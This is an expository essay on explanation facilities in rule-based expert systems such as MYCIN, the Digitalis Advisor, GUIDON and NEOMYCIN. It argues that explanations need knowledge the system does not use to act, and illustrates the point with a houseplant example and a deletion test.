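# Why explanations need information that a system does not use to act: the lesson of expert systems

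## The finding and the background needed to follow it

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human experts. Its builders often write that knowledge as if-then rules. Many early expert systems were medical. In the 1970s, researchers wrote programs that recommended antibiotics, set doses of heart drugs and proposed diagnoses. Many expert systems also have an explanation facility, which answers a user's questions about what the system did or concluded. Lacave and Diez (2004) point out in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that without explanations, users cannot reject a recommendation when it is wrong and hesitate to accept it even when it is right. Swartout notes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that the rules of thumb in these programs fail in unusual cases,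 and that an explanation can help a user notice when a program is working outside the narrow area it covers.

Researchers who built explanation facilities learned that a program must contain information for explanations that it does not need in order to act. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues summarised this lesson in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (2010), as background to their work on simulated characters for training software. They wrote that developers usually explain an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a piece of advice, by the steps that led to it, such as the rules the program applied. Designers have to consider the purpose of explanation while designing the system, and the information that explanations need "must be present, even though not necessary for the generation of behavior". Behaviour here means whatever the system produces, including conclusions, questions,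 advice and actions. As the source of these points, Harbers and colleagues cite a chapter by William Swartout and Johanna Moore in *Second Generation Expert Systems* (David, Krivine and Simmons, 1993), a collection about overcoming the drawbacks of the first expert systems.

The sentence about steps describes only what developers usually do, not whether users are satisfied with the result. The sentence about purpose concerns timing, and means that explanation should not be left until after the program works. The sentence about information is surprising because engineers ordinarily remove parts of a program that make no difference to its output, whereas according to this research they should add such parts. Whether that is good advice depends on how an expert system reaches its answers.

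### Rules, facts and backward chaining

Southwick (1991) notes in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, that people who build expert systems widely agree on keeping two parts separate. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts. The inference engine is a general program that applies whatever rules the knowledge base contains, and it includes nothing about medicine or any other subject.

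Here is a knowledge base of two rules about houseplants, invented for illustration:

> Rule 1. If the lower leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the roots are short of air.
>
> Rule 2. If the roots are short of air, then the owner should stop watering for a week.

Suppose the owner of an ailing plant wants to know whether to stop watering. An engine that works by backward chaining starts from the goal and looks for the facts that would settle it. It searches for a rule that concludes "stop watering" and finds Rule 2, whose condition is that the roots are short of air. No stored fact settles that, so it becomes a new goal, and a second search finds Rule 1, which has two conditions. No rule concludes anything about leaf colour, so the program asks the owner whether the lower leaves are yellow. The owner says yes, and also confirms that the soil is wet. The engine then works forward from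 these answers to the conclusion. It applies Rule 1, adds "the roots are short of air" to its facts, applies Rule 2, and prints the advice.

The trace is the record of those steps in this one case. It contains the goals in the order the engine took them up, the owner's two answers, and the two rules the engine applied.

### Four questions about one piece of advice

If the owner asks what the program did, the trace shows that the owner reported yellow leaves and wet soil, and that the program used Rule 1 to infer a shortage of air and Rule 2 to produce the advice.

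The owner might also interrupt halfway and ask why the program needs information about the soil. The answer comes from the goals further up the chain. Wet soil would complete Rule 1, which would establish the shortage of air and so settle the question about watering. MYCIN, the Stanford program for treating infections, made these two questions standard under the names HOW and WHY.

A more curious owner asks why Rule 1 is right. Why should wet soil leave roots short of air, and what has that to do with yellow leaves? There is a perfectly good answer. Water fills the gaps between soil grains that normally hold air; roots without oxygen take up less nitrogen; the plant then draws nitrogen out of its oldest leaves, which are the lowest ones. None of this is in the knowledge base. The program can repeat Rule 1 as often as the owner likes, but it has no justification for the rule, that is, no account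 of why the rule is a reasonable one as distinct from a report that the engine applied it. (A justification can also be hollow. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, give the case of a system that appeals to the eminence of the physicians behind it, which may win a user's trust and teach the user nothing.)

The last question is why the program asked about the leaves before the soil. The immediate cause is that Rule 1 lists the leaves first and this engine takes conditions from left to right. But whoever wrote the rule chose that order because leaf colour is visible from across the room, while testing the soil means pushing a finger into the pot, which is unnecessary if the leaves are green. The program contains the order but not the reason for it. Southwick describes the same situation in real systems, where designers steer a program by ordering its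 rules and tasks, and the user has no access to the strategy behind the order.

People who used a real system did ask for justifications. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Digitalis Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis, and ask questions aloud while he tried to answer them himself. Some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. Others asked for a justification. One user wanted to know why the program proposed a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. A third kind was about the meaning of words. When the program asked whether renal function was stable, a user could not tell whether kidneys that were abnormal but not changing counted as "stable". The trials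 were informal, and Swartout taped and transcribed them but did no formal analysis, so they don't show how often each kind of question comes up. They do show that medically trained users asked questions that a report of the program's steps would not have answered.

### Why steps are the usual explanation, and where purpose comes in

Showing a system's reasoning steps takes little extra work, because the engine goes through them anyway and a developer only has to store them and translate them into readable sentences. The translation always matches the program because it is generated directly from it. Southwick found that many commercial expert-system shells (ready-made engines to which a customer adds rules) offered minor variations on the same facility. One of them, KEE, had a sophisticated graphical display of its rules and inferences, but the underlying explanation facility was still the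 basic HOW and WHY.

Explanations that are easy for developers to produce are not necessarily useful to users. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that an edited trace of the program's proof helped people who were debugging a knowledge base but had limited value for most others. Looking back on the same period, Mueller and colleagues write that by the mid-1980s it had become widely recognised that a summary of a system's inner workings could be true but incomprehensible to the user, or not what the user wanted to know.

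What the user wants to know depends on the explanation's purpose. Southwick lists reassuring users that a conclusion is sound, persuading them to accept a surprising one, training them, and helping designers find faults. The plant program would need different material for each. A programmer hunting for a bad rule wants the rule numbers and the order in which the rules were used. An owner who only wants to save this plant may be happy with one sentence about yellow leaves and wet soil. An apprentice gardener who hopes to diagnose the next plant without the program needs the part about air and nitrogen, which no rewording of the trace can supply.

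This is why developers have to consider the purpose of explanations when they design a system. They can reword or shorten an explanation later, but only using information that someone has recorded. According to Southwick, the makers of expert system shells had not included a way to capture the additional knowledge that fuller explanations require, so their customers could not easily generate such explanations. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues, who worked on MYCIN, rightly began with the types of explanation that a rule-based system should be able to give, and then asked what knowledge those explanations would need and how to organise it.

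### The deletion test

Swartout gave the clearest early statement of the claim that explanations need information a system does not use to act. He argued that justifying a program requires the knowledge the programmer used to write it, and that the finished program can run well without that knowledge. Similarly, a cook can follow a recipe and make a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

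That suggests we can test any item in a system by deleting it and running the same cases again. If the outputs on those cases stay the same but the system can no longer answer one of the user's questions, the item is explanation-only information. We can try the test on the plant program by supposing that its author has added two notes for the explanation facility to use, one about air in the soil and one about how easy it is to look at leaves.

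| Deleted item | Effect on the program's questions and advice | Question that loses its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | The program can only ask the owner directly whether the roots are short of air | How leaves and soil bear on the advice |
| The stored trace | None | What did the program do? |
| The note on water, air and nitrogen | None | Why is Rule 1 right? |
| The note on leaves being easier to check | None | Why leaves before soil? |

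The trace turns out to be explanation-only information too, at least in a program this simple, where the engine never looks back at its own record. So the division between steps and reasons is not quite the division between what a program uses and what it does not. The difference is in who has to supply the item. Running the program produces the trace, at no cost beyond storage. No number of runs will produce the note about nitrogen; a person who knows it has to put it in, or the program has to derive it from other knowledge that a person put in. (The question "why are you asking me this?" is cheaper still, because the engine cannot work without its list of open goals.)

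The "cases at hand" must be varied enough to give every rule a chance to affect the output. Deleting a working rule about cacti changes nothing if all the plants tested are ferns. The timing of the deletion also matters. If the author of Rule 1 had never learned that waterlogged soil holds little air, there might be no Rule 1, but once the rule exists, the knowledge behind it can be deleted without changing the output. This result holds for a particular system, not for a kind of knowledge in general. Some programs diagnose by reasoning over a causal model, and they would use the link between water and air to reach a diagnosis.

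Harbers and colleagues give two examples from their simulated characters that fit the test well. In the first, a character may hold background beliefs that are always true for it. Such a belief never switches an action on or off, so it does not affect observable behaviour, but it adds useful content to the character's explanations. The second example involves each character's hierarchy of goals, which has actions at the bottom. The simplest explanation of an action names the goal directly above it. A designer can sometimes move an action from one parent goal to another without changing the sequence of actions, and the character then gives a different reason for the same behaviour.

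Programs also contain steps that they need but that make an explanation worse. When the Digitalis Advisor explained how it had checked a patient for myxedema, a thyroid condition, it reported adding the condition to one list, removing it from another, and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Swartout observed that the list-keeping was more likely to confuse a physician than to help, and that the explanation never stated outright that the program was going to lower the dose, which is what a physician would care about.

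Other researchers reached similar conclusions by building systems. Yen (2013), in *Implementing Evidential Reasoning in Expert Systems*, describes GERTIS, a prototype for diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis that weighs evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for assigning belief to groups of hypotheses as well as to single ones. To explain its conclusions, GERTIS needed a record of which hypotheses were subclasses of which, and pointers to the rules that had contributed significantly to a belief. This is weaker support than Swartout's case, because the diagnosis may have used that information too. Neches, Swartout and Moore, in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, argued that existing systems gave limited explanations and were hard to maintain because they did not represent the knowledge and reasoning behind their design. Keeping the notes therefore also helps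 the next programmer who edits Rule 1, who will want to know why it is there. Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, later included justifications, general problem-solving strategies and terminology among the aspects of a design worth capturing. These explain, respectively, why a rule is right, why the steps come in this order, and what "stable" means.

The finding is more an engineering lesson than an experimental result. Anyone can inspect a program and confirm that it lacks the information to answer a given question. The deletion test cannot show whether users need that answer or do better for having it, because those are empirical questions.

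The test also shows that errors in explanation-only information are hard to notice. If deleting the note about nitrogen leaves the advice unchanged, so does replacing it with nonsense. A wrong reason can therefore stay in the system for years, because it never produces wrong advice as a wrong rule eventually does. Swartout raised this problem about explanations that programmers write in advance as fixed text. They can change the code and the text independently, which makes it hard to guarantee that the program does what the text claims. For the same reason, Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, list fidelity first. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the facility should compose it from the same knowledge sources that the system uses to solve problems. They also wanted those sources to include definitions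 of terms and facts about the field, as well as the record of execution, so that the facility could answer the range of questions users ask. These demands conflict in the two-rule plant program. It never uses the reason why wet soil starves roots of air, so an explanation composed only from what it uses cannot give the owner that reason.

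## Explaining by replaying the rules: MYCIN in the 1970s

MYCIN's builders faced an early version of this conflict and chose fidelity. MYCIN advised physicians on infections. It asked numbered questions about the patient and the laboratory cultures, worked out which organisms were probably responsible, and recommended antibiotics. *Explanation* (Davis, 1980) includes a sample consultation in which the program asked 27 questions about a 34-year-old man before listing two probable organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

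The explanation facility was part of the original design. Scott and colleagues wanted MYCIN's decisions to be acceptable, justifiable and instructive. Davis, who developed the facility, thought that users were unlikely to accept a "black box" that printed only its final answers. He did not expect users to know programming. He wanted students to learn from the explanations, experienced physicians to check that the conclusions rested on acceptable reasoning, and the experts who supplied the rules to find gaps and errors in their rules. The builders held these expectations before physicians were surveyed.

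### The history tree

MYCIN used backward chaining, like the plant program, but most of its rules were uncertain. For example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, Rule 009 concludes with a certainty factor of .8 that it is *Neisseria*. Certainty factors run from -1 to 1 and express how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion.

The rules were written in LISP, a programming language, but physicians could read them in English. Scott and colleagues explain that every rule was a combination of elements from a library of about 60, and that each element had an English template with blanks. The facility translated a rule by filling in the blanks. When an expert added a rule built from the same elements, nobody had to write an explanation for it.

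During a consultation, the engine recorded its work in a history tree. Each node was a goal, such as identifying an organism. The node showed whether the program pursued the goal by asking the user or by trying rules, and whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. If a rule needed a fact that the program did not yet have, finding that fact became a new goal, which the engine attached below the rule. In one example, the program is trying to identify an organism and reaches Rule 003, which needs the organism's category. Rule 037 can supply the category, but it needs information about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, so the program asks the user in question 15 of the consultation.

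WHY and HOW are commands for moving around this tree. A user who types WHY instead of answering a question sets off these steps:

1. The facility prints the one-word question in full, so that the user can see how the program has interpreted it.
2. It finds the rule that needs the missing fact, and the higher goal that the rule would help to settle.
3. It prints the higher goal and then the rule, separating the conditions that already hold from those still open.
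4. If the user types WHY again, it repeats the procedure from the higher goal.

HOW goes down the tree. The user types it with the number of a statement in an earlier answer, and the facility looks up where that statement came from. If it came from the user, the facility answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question. Otherwise, it lists the rules that contributed. In one of Davis's examples, Rule 027 gave evidence of .8 that an organism could grow with or without oxygen, Rule 033 gave evidence of .2 against, and the facility reported both along with the combined value of .6.

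HOW also works for goals that the program has not finished with. It then lists the rules the program has used so far and those it may try later, leaving out any whose conditions are already known to be false. A replay of past events cannot show which rules may come later, so Davis had to write special software that simulated what the consultation program would do next. He called this a hand-crafted solution.

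### The case of J. Smith

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces part of a consultation about J. Smith, a patient with meningitis. Question 23 is whether J. Smith is a compromised host, someone whose defences against infection are weakened, for instance by alcoholism or a suppressed immune system. The user replies WHY three times in a row.

| Command | Goal given as the reason | Rule that connects it to the goal below |
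|---|---|---|
| First WHY | Is J. Smith immunosuppressed? | Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed |
| Second WHY | Has J. Smith received corticosteroids? | Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely (1.0) not received corticosteroids |
| Third WHY | Which organisms are causing the infection? | Rule 543: in bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence, a patient on corticosteroids may have *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* |

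The third answer also shows that every condition of Rule 543 already holds except the one about corticosteroids. So the user learns that MYCIN asked a general question about the patient's defences to settle a specific one about steroids, which bears on the diagnosis.

The user then answers "no" to question 23. Rule 343 implies that J. Smith is not immunosuppressed, Rule 395 implies that he has not received corticosteroids, and Rule 543 therefore fails. MYCIN never asks about steroids directly, so a physician who reads the questions might well think the program had overlooked steroids.

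After the consultation, the user can ask about this in ordinary English. The user asks if MYCIN considered whether the patient was receiving steroids. MYCIN replies that Rule 543 could have used that fact, but that the rule's fourth condition was already known to be false. When the user asks how it knew, MYCIN cites Rule 395 and adds that question 23 was the last one it asked before drawing the conclusion. The user then asks what question 23 was, and MYCIN replies that it was the one about the compromised host, asked in order to apply Rule 343. Every answer is correct, but the user needs three questions to get from the steroids back to their own "no".

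The program did not need much understanding of English to do this. Scott and colleagues describe a dictionary of about 1,400 words that reduced each word of a question to a standard form, and about 50 patterns that sorted questions into types. The types included questions about how the program knew something, how it used a piece of information, and why it never tried to find something out. Each type had its own small routine, which searched the history tree or the knowledge base and put what it found into a prepared sentence.

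Questions about what did not happen needed extra logic. When a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the routine looked for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus. It found only Rule 033 and reported that the rule had failed because it required a round organism and this one was a rod. Gilbert later pointed out that a trace containing only the successful rules cannot explain a failure. MYCIN could answer because its history tree also kept the rules that failed.

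### What WHY could not mean

"Why?" is ambiguous, and MYCIN allowed only one reading of it. According to Clancey, the program interpreted WHY as a two-part question: which rule contains this goal, and which goal does that rule reach a conclusion about? The user is then asking where the goal is in the tree. This reading makes sense when the program has just asked an unexpected question, and the program can always answer from its own rules and goals.

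According to Clancey, Davis wrote in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to respond to the other readings, in particular justifications for its rules and knowledge about planning.

In his 1980 chapter Davis gives examples. A user might mean "Why did you ask about that instead of something else?" or "Why did you ask about that now?" Or the user might doubt the rule itself. Rule 050 treats an infection caught in hospital as weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*, and a newcomer could reasonably ask why that is so. The answer is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, but this fact was nowhere in the system. Davis accepted that a program has to stop somewhere, since the user can always go on to ask why those bacteria are common in hospitals. His complaint was that MYCIN could not answer such a question even once. (Rule 543 has the same gap, because it does not contain the reason why steroids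 should point to those organisms.)

Questions about order are a little different, because sometimes the order had no reason behind it that could have been recorded. Clancey distinguishes the order of conditions within a rule from the order of the rules themselves. A rule's author chose the order of its conditions, but MYCIN, like the plant program, lacked the author's reason, so it could not explain why Rule 543 put meningitis before bacterial infection. MYCIN went through the rules themselves in numerical order, which reflected the order in which people had typed them in. If a user asks why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the complete answer is that Rule 535, which considers alcoholism, comes before Rule 543, which considers steroids. A better answer would require changing how the program chooses its next step.

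### What the design gained

The facility read the same rules that the engine was about to apply, so changing a rule also changed its explanation. Davis ranked accuracy above comprehensibility and ease of use. He wrote that this meant resisting the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to follow.

The content of the explanations took almost no extra work to produce, as in the plant program, but developers had to build the templates, dictionary and question routines that presented it. Davis wrote that, with the methods of the time, designers had to consider explanation early because it constrained how the program could reason. He thought a program that diagnosed by calculating probabilities with Bayes' theorem might perform well, but that an account of its steps would make no sense to a physician who did not know the method. He expected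 MYCIN's steps to make sense because they came from medical experts trying to write down their own knowledge. That is plausible, though he acknowledged that he had not tested it formally.

The explanations worked well for debugging. In the consultation about the 34-year-old man, the expert objects to the program's conclusion, and the facility shows him the rule that produced *Pseudomonas*. One of its conditions is that the organism's category is unknown. He asks HOW the program established that. The facility reports that no rule found the category and lists two that failed, one of them because the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. The expert decides that a rule is missing and starts to enter a new one. Davis staged the demonstration by removing a rule to create the fault, and he is also the expert logged in to the session. Still, the same few commands would help anyone who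 had to maintain several hundred rules.

In this mode the facility listed failed rules, which it normally left out because Davis judged that ordinary users had no use for them. So even here the developer had to decide who would read the explanation and why. That decision was easy to carry out because the history tree already contained the failed rules.

### What the explanations inherited

An explanation made by replaying a program has the program's structure, whether or not that structure suits the reader. Davis chose the application of a single rule as the smallest event in the record, so users could not see anything more detailed than that. Sometimes even a single rule was too much detail. For example, Rule 140 concludes that an organism that is gram-positive and a rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. A physician gains nothing from seeing this step, but the explanation included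 it because it was a rule like any other.

Davis tried to fix this with a rough measure of how informative each rule is: -log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a certainty factor of 1, so it scores 0, and less certain rules score higher. The facility added up these values from the current question to the top of the tree and scaled the total to 10. A user could then type "WHY 4" to climb four-tenths of the way in a single answer. If the answer skipped too much, the command EXPLAIN filled in the missing steps.

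Davis named the measure's main weaknesses. Certainty factors are not probabilities, so there is no formal basis for taking their logarithms. The measure also ignores what the user already knows, although a familiar rule tells a physician much less than a new one with the same certainty factor. The J. Smith case suggests a further problem. Rules 343 and 395 are both certain, so the measure would count both as containing no information. A compressed answer in Davis's format names only the two ends of the chain, so it would say roughly that the program is asking about a compromised host in order to find the organisms causing the infection. It would leave out the steroids, which are the only connection between the two. People hardly used the feature. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, attribute this to users having to ask for a summary and choose its level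 of detail themselves.

Wallis and Shortliffe also observed that most of MYCIN's answers cited one rule at a time, so a user had to call up all the rules to piece together the overall argument. Gilbert similarly criticises trace explanations in general for following the organisation of the knowledge base, which often makes a conclusion hard to understand.

Other parts of MYCIN's behaviour were not in the tree. The program immediately asked a few standard questions about every new culture or organism, because physicians are used to presenting cases that way. No rule produced these questions, so Davis had to write a special response for them. The choice of drugs was a more serious omission. Complex LISP code did much of the work of finding the smallest set of drugs that covered the likely organisms with few side effects, and WHY and HOW could not reach that code. A physician could therefore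 question the diagnosis in detail but not much of the reasoning behind the prescription, which was the advice he or she would act on.

*Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, which expands a 1977 conference paper, describes the remedy, which was a version of the drug-selection program that kept records of its decisions. The program used them to explain what had happened during the selection and why the output was not different. A physician who asks why the program did not choose another drug needs to know about the options it rejected. A designer has to plan for such records, because ordinary code does not keep them when it runs.

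Davis also questioned the assumption that a replay is an explanation. He noted that when people explain how they solved a hard problem, they often do not retrace their steps, because solving it has shown them a shorter way to see the answer. A program could do the same if its explanations were separate from its execution. He thought this would be more flexible but harder, since the explanations would need a basis other than the execution.

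### Translating a program's code into English

Programs written without if-then rules can also be explained from their code. Silverman (1975), in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisory*, described a program that planned digitalis doses and then adjusted the plan according to the patient's response. Swartout (1977), in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, enabled a digitalis program to explain itself in English. The program was written in OWL, a programming language based on English, as a set of procedures, or sequences of instructions for carrying out a task.

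Most of the explanations came directly from the code and from a record that the OWL interpreter made as it ran the code. The program could describe its general method from the code alone, and it used the record to describe how it had applied that method to a particular patient. It could also explain how it had obtained a piece of information and how it had used it. If a user changed an earlier answer, the program updated its results without recomputing everything and briefly described what the change had affected.

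Swartout knew that a translation of badly organised code would be a bad explanation, so he tried to make each procedure correspond to a single idea that a physician would recognise, such as checking the cardiac rhythm. MYCIN's steps were already roughly the right size because they came from the experts' rules, but the Digitalis Advisor's programmer had to organise the code with its future readers in mind. The need for explanation had again affected how a system was designed.

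This helped only partly, because the code still contained operations that only the computer needed, like the list-keeping in the explanation of the myxedema check. Gilbert, citing Swartout's report, adds that such explanations included arithmetic and repeated any deduction that the program had made more than once.

One exchange in the report shows the limits of translation. The program asks whether the patient's ventricles, the lower chambers of the heart, have taken on a regular rhythm, and the user types "why?" The answer begins with two sentences translated from the program's list of current goals: its top goal is to begin therapy, and it is now trying to check the cardiac rhythm. The rest explains that in a patient with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers, a regular ventricular rhythm may be a sign of digitalis poisoning. The physician surely wanted to know this, but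 the program did not derive it from its code. Swartout had written that part in advance and attached it to the question as fixed text. Four years later he described XPLAIN, a system meant to derive such reasons.

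## Teaching from MYCIN's rules and what was missing, 1979 to 1984

MYCIN's builders had expected students to learn from its explanations. Clancey tried this with GUIDON, a program that taught medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, he argued that letting students run MYCIN and type WHY would be an inefficient way to teach them. A student would have to ask an exhaustive series of questions to find everything MYCIN had considered, and MYCIN kept no record of what the student already knew.

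In a GUIDON session the student plays the consulting physician. The program gives the patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports. The student asks for whatever else seems relevant and proposes organisms that might be causing the infection. MYCIN has already solved the same case, so GUIDON can compare the student's questions and hypotheses with MYCIN's and comment on the differences.

MYCIN had about 450 rules by then. About a fifth of them typically contributed to a conclusion in any one case, which could still be too many to discuss, so GUIDON had a second set of rules for teaching. Some estimated which of MYCIN's conclusions the student had probably reached too, taking into account how complex a medical rule was and how far the student had got in medical school. Others chose which medical rule to bring up next, favoring one that would sharply change the current belief about a hypothesis.

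In a sample session with GUIDON, a first-year student who has been reading about meningitis in burned patients asks for such a case, then asks how the burn is relevant. Citing Rule 578, GUIDON correctly replies that the burn will support the conclusion that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* may be present, but the reply only repeats the rule.

A medical expert had attached a paragraph to Rule 578 about how severe burns become infected. The surface of the burn is sterile for a short time, and then a mixture of bacteria colonises it. By the third day gram-negative organisms dominate, and by the fifth they have invaded the tissue underneath. *Pseudomonas* is among the most common of these organisms, and infection with it is often fatal. MYCIN would give *Pseudomonas* a certainty of .5 in such a patient with or without this paragraph, so it passes the deletion test for explanation-only information. But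 the paragraph was fixed text, which a program can print but cannot reason with. Clancey later concluded that GUIDON could not justify MYCIN's rules, because nothing in MYCIN encoded how the concepts in a rule were related.

### What physicians had been filling in

In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) wrote that the team had thought of GUIDON as applications engineering, and that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could help a student. The facility had not changed, but its earlier users had been physicians, who already knew much of what it left out.

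Part of the gap was deliberate. According to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter on the MYCIN project, the builders knew that many rules jumped from A to E without mentioning B, C and D. They left out the intermediate steps if including them would neither improve the program's treatment advice nor help clinicians understand it. Physicians take a similar shortcut when they give a diuretic for congestive heart failure, typically considering how the drug works only if a patient fails to respond. Adding the missing steps would have taken a lot of time without improving MYCIN's advice, so leaving them out was sensible for a program that advised physicians, but it became a defect when the users were students.

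### Three kinds of knowledge behind the steroids rule

Clancey reexamined MYCIN's rules and sorted what they left out into support, structural and strategic knowledge. His main example, from the case of J. Smith, was Rule 543, which treats steroids as evidence for three organisms in bacterial meningitis.

Support knowledge justifies the rule. Here, it is the fact that steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

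Structural knowledge consists of the categories that the rule's terms belong to. Taking steroids is one of several things that make a patient a compromised host. The three organisms are gram-negative rods, which are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis, which is a kind of infection. Someone who knows these categories can see that Rule 543 is an instance of a wider pattern, in which a weakened patient with bacterial meningitis may have one of the unusual organisms. MYCIN's knowledge base contained the rule but did not state this pattern, or even that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

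Strategic knowledge is the plan for deciding what to consider and when. A physician with a list of possible diagnoses should look for anything that would broaden the list, which is why steroids come up. This advice mentions neither steroids nor meningitis. It leads to Rule 543 only through the groupings, because compromised-host factors are the ones that broaden the list in bacterial meningitis, and steroids are one of those factors. Clancey called such a grouping a "handle" for applying a general strategy to specific medical knowledge.

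### Why a rule is right

How much support knowledge a rule needs depends on what kind of rule it is. Clancey found four kinds of justification in MYCIN.

| Justification | Example | What makes the rule reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (.6) | The properties of that class of organism |
| Cause | Steroids suggest gram-negative rods in bacterial meningitis | A process in the body that connects the two |
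| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge, including knowledge of how people live |
| Domain fact | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed was not administered adequately | The medical definition of "adequately", which requires enough of the drug in the body |

A definition, a property or an everyday fact only needs to be stated, but a causal rule needs a longer explanation because it leaves out the process it depends on. Physicians did not fully understand many of these processes. Most of MYCIN's causal rules described medical complications, which are hard to explain in terms of anatomy and physiology. Their certainty factors reflected both how likely a diagnosis was and how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment.

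Clancey's favourite causal rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient less than 8 years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled joining the project in January 1975 and writing an essay that April on why this rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

The full argument goes like this:

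1. The drug settles in a young child's growing bones through a chemical process called chelation.
2. The child's permanent teeth turn black.
3. This is an undesirable change in the body.
4. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

The first two steps are biology, and the third is a social judgement. MYCIN contained none of these steps and still handled tetracycline correctly, because they come out the same way in nearly every case. The chemistry is the same in every six-year-old, and parents everywhere don't want their children to have black teeth. Only the patient's age varies, so the program only has to check age.

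A tutor still has to decide how much of the argument to give, because there is always another level of detail. The tetracycline argument soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already know. Most of MYCIN's reasons for withholding an antibiotic are undesirable changes in the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. Once a student hears that tetracycline discolours teeth, the rule fits this familiar pattern and the student can accept it without further explanation.

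So explaining a rule often means relating it to a more general idea rather than describing the mechanism in more detail. Another MYCIN rule goes directly from a white blood cell count below 2.5 to *E. coli* (.75), *Pseudomonas* (.5) and *Klebsiella* (.5). A teacher would explain that a count this low is called leukopenia, which is a form of immunosuppression, and that an immunosuppressed patient is a compromised host. Compromised hosts tend to be infected by organisms already in the body, including these three. MYCIN's knowledge base did not even contain the term "leukopenia".

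Clancey describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule that connects alcoholism with *Diplococcus* meningitis, the explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient a compromised host. Readers had to infer that the bacteria then travel through the blood to the membranes around the brain.

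An explanation can be false and still help students. Teachers had long told medical students to think of bacteria as eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited the explanation, but the rule still holds and the explanation still helps people remember it. If researchers measured only how well students applied the rule, they would judge this a good explanation.

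### Strategy in the order of the conditions

MYCIN pursued its goals in the order that a rule listed its conditions, and rule authors used this order to make the program behave sensibly.

Some rules, for instance, required that the patient had undergone surgery and neurosurgery. The first condition is logically redundant, since anyone who has had neurosurgery has had surgery. It is there so that the program asks the general question first and skips the specific one if the answer is no. Clancey called such a condition a screening clause.

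Rule 535, about alcoholism, has five conditions, and they do three different jobs:

- The first three (the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the meningitis is bacterial) set the context in which the rule applies.
- The fourth, that the patient is over 17, is a screening clause based on the assumption that children are not alcoholics.
- The fifth, that the patient is an alcoholic, is the evidence that the rule is really about.

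MYCIN stored all five in the same way, so its explanation facility could not tell a reader which one mattered.

The rule authors were not consistent about this. They wrote some screening relations as separate rules, such as the rule that a patient who has not had surgery has not had cardiac surgery. Rules 343 and 395 in the J. Smith case have the same form. WHY could display these relations because they were written as rules. If the authors had expressed them through the order of conditions, WHY could not have shown why one question came before the other.

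Clancey traced the order in which MYCIN settled its goals and found a plan that no rule stated. The program first established whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis or one of two other types, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and finally which bacteria to treat. It worked from the general to the specific, as a physician might. MYCIN could carry out this plan but, unlike a physician who teaches, could not describe it to a student.

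Below that level the program had no plan. In one consultation it asked in turn about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two other illnesses, removal of the spleen, and burns. Crowding is evidence for one organism, alcoholism for others and burns for *Pseudomonas*. The questions followed the order of the rule numbers, which Clancey called "completely arbitrary" in the 1982 version of his analysis, so a student could not find a line of thought behind them. The researchers had to build a reason for the order into the program before it could explain that order to students.

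Davis had already provided a mechanism for this with metarules, which are rules about which other rules to use first. One metarule made MYCIN try rules about Enterobacteriaceae before rules about gram-positive rods when the patient had a pelvic abscess. The principle behind this order is to consider common causes first. But the metarule doesn't include that principle, and a different infection would need another metarule based on the same unstated principle. Clancey wanted the program to contain the principle itself.

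### NEOMYCIN and strategic explanations

The result was NEOMYCIN, a reorganised and extended version of MYCIN's knowledge base. Clancey and Letsinger presented it in *NEOMYCIN* as a psychological model of diagnosis that could serve as a basis for teaching. They separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts and added diseases that compete with infection as explanations for a patient's symptoms. They described these additions as essentially the knowledge a person would need to use MYCIN properly, such as when to suspect an infectious disease.

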